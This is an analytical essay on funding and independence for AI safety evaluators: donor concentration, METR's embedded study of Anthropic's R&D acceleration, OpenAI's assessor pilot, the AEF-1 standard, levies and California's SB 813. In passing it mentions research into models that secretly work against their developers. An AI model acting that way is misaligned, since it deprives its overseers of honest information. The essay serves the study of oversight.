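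The evaluator's survival can then depend on the judgment of one program officer, who may be excellent but has limited time and may be wrong. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that Coefficient declined to give $1 million, saying there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." As a rejected applicant, the founder is not a neutral source. The article also describes Coefficient moving toward creating new grantees by identifying gaps, recruiting founders and starting projects to fill them. A funder that does this influences an organization's priorities before the organization has set any of its own.

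The best evidence that organizations adjust their plans in anticipation of a funder's reaction comes from an adviser to wealthy donors, who recalled strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. This is one person's recollection, and the organizations weren't necessarily evaluators. Asking is also sensible when one funder provides most of the budget. It becomes drift if staff then drop a plan they believe in because of the answer, and the anecdote doesn't show whether they did.

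A single funder's scandal or bad luck can also damage the whole field. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its foundation stopped making grants. It had provided a much smaller share of the field's funding than Coefficient does now.

The adviser would rather see a second funder of Coefficient's size than a Coefficient twice as large. Grantees rejected by one could apply to the other, and each funder might notice what the other had missed. But experienced grantmakers are scarce, so the new funder would probably hire some of Coefficient's, who might make the same decisions there. Its early grants would also probably be worse, and the two might unknowingly fund the same project.

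The most serious objection to having several funders is that a harmful project has more chances to win support. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous piece of research. With one funder, the risk is 10 percent. With five who decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The usual reply is that a handful of large funders can consult each other before they decide, whereas a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. That seems reasonable for two or three funders but less convincing for fifteen, and the more closely funders coordinate, the more they act like a single funder.

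The adviser also has a stake in the answer, and disclosed it. New donors who follow this advice would need help choosing where to give, and the adviser runs an advisory firm and a small fund that could grow. Coefficient's case for more funders is somewhat more persuasive because Coefficient would give up some of its dominance, although it also offers to advise the new funders.

### Dependence without proof of altered findings

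Neither Bak-Coleman nor Curi identifies a report that an evaluator changed for a donor. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because probably only the people who wrote a draft would know it had been softened. The evidence from published work is mixed. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings, but its score has fallen from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. (The article calls this three downgrades, though the scores show two.) The top ranking could reflect favoritism or better safety practices, but favoritism is a poor explanation for the falling scores.

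Epoch's list of grants shows that Coefficient gave Epoch $47.8 million. Coefficient assigned about $3.4 million of this to particular purposes, including $2.7 million for tracking data centers, and listed the other 93 percent as general support. An evaluator with that much flexible money has considerable freedom to choose its subjects, at least until the next grant is due. But Dosti's experience in Bangalore shows that flexible money doesn't guarantee that freedom.

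Influence is easier to see in which organizations get money. Holly Elmore runs the American branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Bass accuses the same network of paying to spread alarm. Neither motive alone would explain why a funder paid for warnings about catastrophe but did not support PauseAI.

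The two accusations are easier to reconcile if funders favor a particular kind of concern. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, such as testing models. People who work at AI companies or have invested in them can support an evaluator wholeheartedly but would find it harder to support a group that wants the companies to stop. The selection effect could therefore leave the field with many organizations that measure how dangerous the models are and few that argue against building them. Transformer, which made a similar prediction about gifts from Anthropic's staff, disclosed that Coefficient is its own main funder.

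Researchers could test whether funding softens evaluators' findings by comparing different evaluators' reports on the same models. If funders' indirect stakes influence findings, evaluators funded largely by Anthropic's investors and staff would criticize Anthropic less than other evaluators do, and perhaps criticize OpenAI more. A full comparison would require more evaluators to publish what share of their income comes from each source, but Transluce and Epoch already disclose enough to begin one.

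## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR turns down money from AI companies, but it can't study what happens inside a company without that company's permission. If a donor stops giving, METR can look for another, but only Anthropic can show it test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. An evaluator that takes no fee may therefore still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates.

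In autumn 2026 several organizations agreed to work as embedded assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI. Their terms show what a company can still control when it doesn't pay its assessor.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. The project had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it did provide free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models.

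METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

This finding is a poor test of METR's independence, because Anthropic had no clear reason to dislike it. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors even if it alarms regulators. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

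METR's comments on Anthropic's risk report are more informative. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have passed that mark. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic could have left both points out. Anthropic also let METR publish them, although they came partly from a confidential document.

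### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), writing that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

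The redactions matter because the public evidence leaves room for disagreement. METR's main analysis found that test scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about the tests gave anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that the public can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

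Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason for some secrecy, but Anthropic alone decided which details were too sensitive, and it also had a commercial reason to keep them secret. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would at least let someone else judge whether the redactions were justified.

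METR had lost much less to redactions in an earlier report, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, no company's redactions were important to that report's conclusions. The difference may be that the later study asked about the research methods Anthropic most wanted to hide from competitors. If so, evaluators with deeper access may often learn more but be able to show readers a smaller part of their evidence.

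Anthropic dropped one of the planned checks midway, which could be more troubling than the redactions. METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but it hadn't reached a conclusion when Anthropic dropped the check. The right to disclose redactions doesn't help much here, because there was no finding to redact. METR could only tell readers that the check wasn't completed. Meta limits its Oversight Board in a similar way by deciding which policy questions to ask it. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data, although METR said it got more access than it had expected.

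### Free tokens and the next invitation

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that Anthropic's free tokens are a form of payment to METR because Anthropic could sell them for cash. Tokens that METR needs to analyze Anthropic's data are fairly harmless, like the electricity an inspector uses at a factory. But METR says it also uses tokens from companies for its own research and engineering, so a company that stopped supplying them could slow work unrelated to its assessment. Gyges thinks the tokens are worth millions of dollars but gives no accounts to support the figure.

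Gyges also objected that METR has no authority "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion." Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the law requires banks to accept supervisors even if they dislike them, whereas Anthropic can stop inviting METR. METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Gyges doubted that a group of about 35 people could keep track of a company with thousands of employees in any case.

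So far, though, METR hasn't lost access because of its criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access for an eleven-week study. On October 15, while that study was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, a few weeks after METR published criticism of OpenAI too.

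The companies also have reasons to keep METR. Both had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, few organizations have the necessary skills, and expelling one after a harsh report would look bad. This gives METR some power over the companies, but that power would probably weaken if the public lost interest or more organizations could do the work. Readers also can't tell from the published criticism whether METR ever softened a draft to get invited back.

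Anthropic says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team that works at the company's desks, on its equipment and with its data depends on it operationally in the ordinary sense. Anthropic presumably means something narrower, since a strict reading would rule out the access it is offering.

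### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. The first agreements followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models; METR; and Transluce.

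The table compares METR's November report on Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
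|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Fee from the company | None | – | None |
| Computing power | Free tokens from Anthropic | Supplied by OpenAI | Paid for by OpenAI |
| Who approves staff | – | – | OpenAI |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
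| Where disputes go | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

METR will presumably take no fee from OpenAI either. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities, but it must stay within that run and use only the access and resources OpenAI has agreed to.

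Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than a watchdog's. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but the figure also shows how much an AI company might offer one of its assessors.

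Transluce's agreement gives OpenAI the most control over results about models it uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. As Brinsa pointed out about Anthropic, a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. The restriction could therefore hide the results that matter most. METR's terms at Anthropic were looser in this respect, because its published analysis included scores from unreleased models. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take a dispute directly to the committee.

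Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a team skipped a planned safety review and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and careless remarks, but it also lets the company keep an accurate statement out of the report when no document supports it.

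The assessors got some useful rights in exchange. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which gives the company a reason not to refuse. Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the deal.

### Less access than promised

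NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

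OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, said the company was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that mattered most for important safety claims. All of this may be true, but it doesn't explain why the access was narrower than Altman had promised two months earlier, in September, when the lack of standards was already known.

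The assessors seem to agree with part of the criticism. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on September 29, 2026, argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted much less access. This could be the start of mission drift, if Apollo gradually lowers its standard to what companies will allow. It could also be a sensible first step, since refusing would have left Apollo with no access. Apollo called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, so its next agreement will show more clearly whether it still holds to the September standard.

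Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen four credible partners, but thought the company seemed to be backing away from Altman's pledge. Both points are fair, because the pilot gives outsiders information they didn't have before, but OpenAI still decides how much they get.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce will report the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluators whose independence Joe Bak-Coleman had questioned in November. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites the December 2025 version. Under the standard, the company whose system is under evaluation must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." For weaker ties, the standard mostly requires only disclosure. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant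 to the evaluation, and a checklist lists particular ones to look for.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) called the standard "Swiss cheese." Bak-Coleman's objection about recent employment is persuasive. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors." Someone who left OpenAI last month could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past ties too, and *PNAS* goes back four years. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's spring report on OpenAI and three other companies. His OpenAI job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers a recent job, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it.

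The standard could require reports to disclose an assessor's recent work at an AI company without excluding that assessor. A line saying that someone used to work at OpenAI would take almost no effort to add, so this gap is hard to defend.

The AEF-1 checklist also doesn't cover job offers. While METR was assessing Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR correctly answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A less careful evaluator could follow the standard and say nothing. A stricter rule would remove a person from the assessment as soon as talks began, because a reviewer who can correct biased writing may still not notice that a question was never asked. OpenAI's protocols for its pilot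 do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Bak-Coleman's point about competitors is correct but matters less for now. AEF-1 bars the examined company from controlling its evaluator. It doesn't bar control by that company's rivals, and the evaluator only has to disclose their equity stakes. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If the stake influenced Goodfire, it would more likely make Goodfire harsh on OpenAI than lenient, and OpenAI knows enough to protect itself. It would be more dangerous if rival companies each had a stake in the other's evaluator, because both evaluators might have a reason to be lenient.

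AEF-1 also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, according to Bak-Coleman. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares is separate from Anthropic, so its grants to an evaluator of Anthropic don't count as control by the company. The general duty of disclosure might cover such a stake, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own, and the checklist has no specific question that would require it to find out. This omission is serious because several of the largest funders of AI safety have ties to Anthropic's first investors. Asking about the investments of any donor who provides more than, say, 10 percent of the evaluator's income would address most of the risk.

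Assessors' dependence on companies for future access is the hardest problem to fix. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address it. That is largely right, because a disclosure standard for evaluators can't require companies to invite them back. Disclosure also does little good when every embedded assessor has the same conflict. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, for example, begins in early December and lasts six weeks, and the two organizations intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce may well be negotiating its next agreement with OpenAI while it writes its report on the company.

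The company's contract with the evaluator could do more to protect the evaluator's independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year terms that specify how long access lasts and how the parties renew it. If Transluce had a right to three years of access, for example, the company couldn't easily cut it off after a harsh first report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. An evaluator that must leave anyway has less reason to soften its findings, but its successor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Rotation also won't help much if the company picks the successor, as polluting plants in Gujarat picked their auditors under the old audit system.

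### The White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have also made commitments to the US government about outside scrutiny under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Anthropic described one of these commitments as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators."

That wording covers both paid and unpaid work, and it isn't clear who will choose or pay the auditors. If each company chooses and pays its own, they will have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors once had. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen their own assessors so far. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a large consulting firm, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face.

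According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November pilot as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord. If the White House accepts that, a company could satisfy the pledge with a few short agreements whose scope it sets, even if the assessors can't publish what they learn about its internal models. The companies could also choose commercial auditors that know little about AI but have long experience in keeping clients happy.

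European regulators haven't settled the question of independence either. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026), the EU's AI Office asked experts what independence and qualifications to expect of outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models. The office's answer could matter more than the Accord, a voluntary pledge to the White House, because the Commission can fine companies that break the EU's AI Act.

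## Funding structures for AI evaluators compared

The White House Accord leaves open who will choose and pay the outside auditors that AI companies promised to bring in. It also doesn't define independence, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain from stricter standards.

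Most of the available arrangements are versions of six funding structures:

| Structure | Who can withhold the money | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the scope | What happens when a funder leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the examined company | The company | The company | The company, by contract | The evaluator needs another client |
| Several donors, with a cap on each | Each donor, up to the cap | Donors choose whom to fund, companies whom to admit | The evaluator, within the access it gets | Income falls by no more than the cap |
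| Endowment or trust | Nobody, once the money is paid in | Whoever wrote the founding documents, then the trustees | The founding documents | Nothing, until the money runs out |
| Public appropriation | The legislature or ministers | The government | The government | The agency shrinks or closes |
| Joint funding by opposed parties | Either party | A board that both accept | The board, after hearing both | The evaluator loses money and its claim to balance |
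| Levy paid into a pool | No single company, though lawmakers can end it | The pool, by lottery or rule | The law or the pool's managers | The other companies can make up the difference |

A company that hires an evaluator usually gives it access, which is one advantage of fees over donations. The other structures separate the evaluator's funding from the company but don't by themselves secure access.

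*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to self-review, the second to a separate team in the same reporting line, and the third to an outside organization paid by the party it examines, which describes most outside audits of algorithms. The highest grade goes to an examiner that someone else appoints and pays, and that has enforceable rights of access. An evaluator can meet only some of these conditions. METR, for example, took no fee from Anthropic but had no enforceable right of access.

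### Donor caps and ProPublica

A cap on each donor's share of funding makes an evaluator less dependent on any one donor, but it can cost a young evaluator much of its budget. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year, of which one foundation gives $12 million and many small donors give $8 million. Under a 50 percent cap, it could accept only $8 million from the foundation, for a total of $16 million. Under a 25 percent cap, it could accept only about $2.7 million from the foundation, and its budget would fall by almost half, to $10.7 million.

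ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom in New York, diversified its funding by adding donors as it grew. Before it began publishing in 2008, Herbert and Marion Sandler, who had made their fortune in mortgage lending, pledged about $10 million a year, nearly its whole budget. Other foundations and readers later contributed, and by the mid-2010s they together gave more than the Sandlers. A strict cap on any one funder's share would have kept ProPublica from starting at close to that size.

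ProPublica's years of dependence on its dominant donors still carried a risk. It began work as the American housing market was collapsing, and those donors had a personal interest in how journalists explained the crisis. Later gifts from other donors couldn't remove that conflict from the early coverage.

An AI evaluator would find it harder than ProPublica did to reduce its dependence on a single funder. Many readers will give to a newsroom whose stories they enjoy, but few people will give to an organization that publishes technical reports on AI agents. Several of the large donors who might make up the difference have ties to AI companies. A cap on one funder's share of the budget would be more realistic if it tightened over, say, five years than if it applied in full from the first grant.

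### How long a reserve lasts

An evaluator's savings give it time to find new money. If it has been spending exactly what it raises, makes no cuts and finds no replacement, the calculation is:

months = 12 × reserve ÷ (annual spending × share of income lost)

The evaluator in the example spends $20 million a year. With $10 million in reserve, it could survive for these periods:

| What happens | Annual shortfall | Time before the money runs out |
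|---|---|---|
| A funder of 25 percent leaves | $5 million | 24 months |
| A funder of 60 percent leaves | $12 million | 10 months |
| Two funders of 25 percent leave together | $10 million | 12 months |
| A funder of 60 percent leaves, and the evaluator cuts spending by $4 million | $8 million | 15 months |
| A funder of 60 percent leaves after a year's notice | $12 million | 22 months from the notice |

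A year's notice from the dominant funder helps an evaluator nearly as much as having a main funder that provides only 25 percent of its funding. An evaluator that can't diversify could therefore ask its main funder to promise notice, which costs the funder much less than a larger grant. The third row is the main concern if several donors' wealth depends on AI shares.

None of these figures helps if the evaluator loses access. If the AI company it studies most closely stops admitting it, the evaluator still has its income and its $10 million reserve and can pay its staff indefinitely, but they have no unreleased models to test and nobody to interview.

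An evaluator can buy some of what a company would otherwise provide. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is 2 percent of the example evaluator's annual spending, and its reserve could pay for the credits for 25 such investigations. OpenAI sells these credits to anyone, but an evaluator can't buy its internal records.

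*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* similarly distinguishes grants from credits. It treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulators in other industries partly relieve the pressure on auditors to protect their access. All three limit what the examined company can refuse, which an evaluator's savings cannot do.

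Fortune (2026) reported that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But signing the code is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues noted that its requirement for outside evaluation depends on whether a company can find qualified assessors.

### What an endowment would cost

An endowment has to be very large to pay for an evaluator indefinitely. At a withdrawal rate of 4 percent a year, $20 million a year requires $500 million. A trust that spends down its capital needs much less money, since $100 million would last five years even if it earned nothing. But the evaluator eventually faces the same renewal problem as Meta's Oversight Board.

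In most fields $500 million would be out of reach, but it is less than half of 1 percent of what Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away. An evaluator that received Anthropic shares could sell them as soon as the rules allowed, after which its income would no longer depend on Anthropic's success. A single gift of shares would be safer than annual gifts from the same people, who could stop giving after a critical report. Some readers would still be suspicious because of where the money came from.

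An endowment protects an evaluator from losing its funding for being honest, but it also removes the financial pressure to work quickly and stay up to date. That is a serious drawback in a field where a test can lose its value within a year. Fixed terms for the trustees and a published outside review every few years would help.

### Who would want the opposite result?

The Health Effects Institute could use joint funding because its two funders, carmakers and their regulator, wanted different things. An AI evaluator would need a second funder that loses money when AI systems cause harm, and insurers are the obvious candidates. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money.

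Funding from insurers works only for risks they cover. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies has no reason to pay for tests, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. Insurers also pay only for harm that someone can claim for. An insurer might fund good tests of whether an AI agent deletes a customer's files, but it would have less interest in whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the resulting catastrophe could bankrupt it whatever the tests had found.

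Businesses that buy AI systems could also fund evaluators. A hospital wants to know whether a model gives bad advice, and a bank wants to know whether it leaks data. Like insurers, they would probably pay for tests of their own risks and leave out dangers that mainly affect other people.

### The accounting levy

US accounting provides the closest precedent for a levy. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private organization, writes the rules American companies follow when they report their profits. Until 2002 it relied partly on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies that were subject to those rules. After the energy company Enron hid its debts and collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which replaced the contributions with a mandatory fee on public companies.

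The act replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on public companies, divided roughly in proportion to their market value. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, and funded it with a similar fee. Companies find it hard to avoid paying, because an auditor may not give a clean opinion on a company's accounts while its share of the PCAOB fee is overdue.

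It is hard to tell how much the levy changed FASB's conduct. In 1994, FASB abandoned a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense after fierce opposition from companies and the Senate. In 2004, with the levy in place, it adopted such a rule even though the House had voted to limit it. The secure income may have helped, but the Enron scandal had also made flattering accounts much harder to defend, and the Senate's opposition would have mattered in 1994 however FASB was funded.

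NTIA, a US government agency that has studied how to hold AI developers accountable, considered the accounting system as a model. It judged that letting private bodies lead on standards under a regulator's supervision had been "relatively effective" for financial audits.

Sarbanes-Oxley is a weaker precedent for a pool that assigns examiners, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The act moved that choice from managers to a committee of independent directors. The levy pays for writing the rules and inspecting the auditors, but not for the audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could work alongside any of the six structures. It would probably catch the worst auditors, but the others would still want to please their clients.

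A levy also doesn't protect an organization from the lawmakers who created it. In a May 2025 letter, the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group (2025) opposed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and removed its funding requirements. The board survived, and Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* described it as still revising its rules in May 2026.

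The accounting profession's earlier attempt to supervise itself did worse. Its institute had set up a Public Oversight Board in consultation with the SEC. According to an account included in a letter to the Senate from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the board lost its role when the SEC designed a new regulatory system in private talks with the accountants' institute and the five largest firms. The board asked to take part and was promised consultation, but was only told what the others had decided.

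### Proposals for a pool

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors itself. Each leading company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and compared it with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. If five companies paid $30 million each, the fund would have $150 million a year, enough for seven evaluators like the one in the example.

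An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that philanthropists could add to the fund and that insurers might eventually reward companies for credible assessments.

The plan asks companies to contribute but, unlike a levy, doesn't require them to, so a company could leave after a bad report. Because each company would pay a percentage of its own spending, the others wouldn't automatically make up the difference, and losing one of the five in this example would cut the fund by 20 percent. That is much better than an evaluator losing its only client, but all five companies might lose interest at about the same time.

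*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, would give the government a larger role through a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors and assigns them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system. But a company with something to hide has the strongest reason to stay out, so the clearinghouse would need to make membership valuable, such as by offering preference in government contracts.

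Brundage and colleagues list levies and regulator-run pools among the alternatives to having the auditee pay, and suggest that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing. But they found little evidence about how well the alternatives work, so they don't recommend any payment model, even though the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all benefit from a pool.

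An article from the Council on Foreign Relations proposes dividing the costs by purpose instead. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use. This protects the definitions well from industry influence, but the companies could still influence results through the tools, for example by paying for good tests of hacking and neglecting tests of manipulation.

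At least one company that would pay supports the general idea. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework calls for licensing evaluators, pooling funds and stopping developers from shopping around for an evaluator. Anthropic already gives outside evaluators access, so a compulsory system might be less of a burden to it than to rivals that don't.

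### California's laws and other bills

California has come closest to putting rules about auditors' money into law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The other bill creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

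The signed text of SB 813, on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, explicitly does not require any developer to have an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, called the framework voluntary. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates what the bill does.

SB 813 lets the examined company pay a verifier at "reasonable market rates," as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. This rules out paying directly for a favorable report, but a verifier can still hope that one will bring another contract. Market rates can also be too low, as in Gujarat, where they didn't even cover the cost of the measurements. California's agency could address this by publishing a minimum budget for each type of assessment.

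The law's other protections are more useful. A verifier can't depend on the examined company for its operations or management, and each year it must report relevant changes in its funding. If it redacts part of that annual report, it generally has to explain why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The agency will also write procedures for suspending verifiers with conflicts of interest.

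According to the history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. That would have made certificates valuable and created a market for lenient ones. Under the signed version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Lawmakers also dropped a state commission that could have charged verifiers fees to cover its costs. The signed law includes neither that fee nor an appropriation, so the agency will need other funding to supervise anyone.

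A newer California bill, the proposed Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to a December 7 report (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Newsom had already asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). If California requires them, how they are chosen will matter more, because a company that must admit an evaluator will want the most lenient one available.

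The three arrangements for AI with the clearest payment rules are all less compulsory than their precedents:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The examined company may | The company | Yes |
| AI Assessment Fund | AI companies and possibly donors | The fund | Yes |
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Yes |
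| US company audits | Each company, with a levy for oversight | A committee of the company's directors | No |
| Gujarat's pollution audits since 2015 | Each plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random | No |

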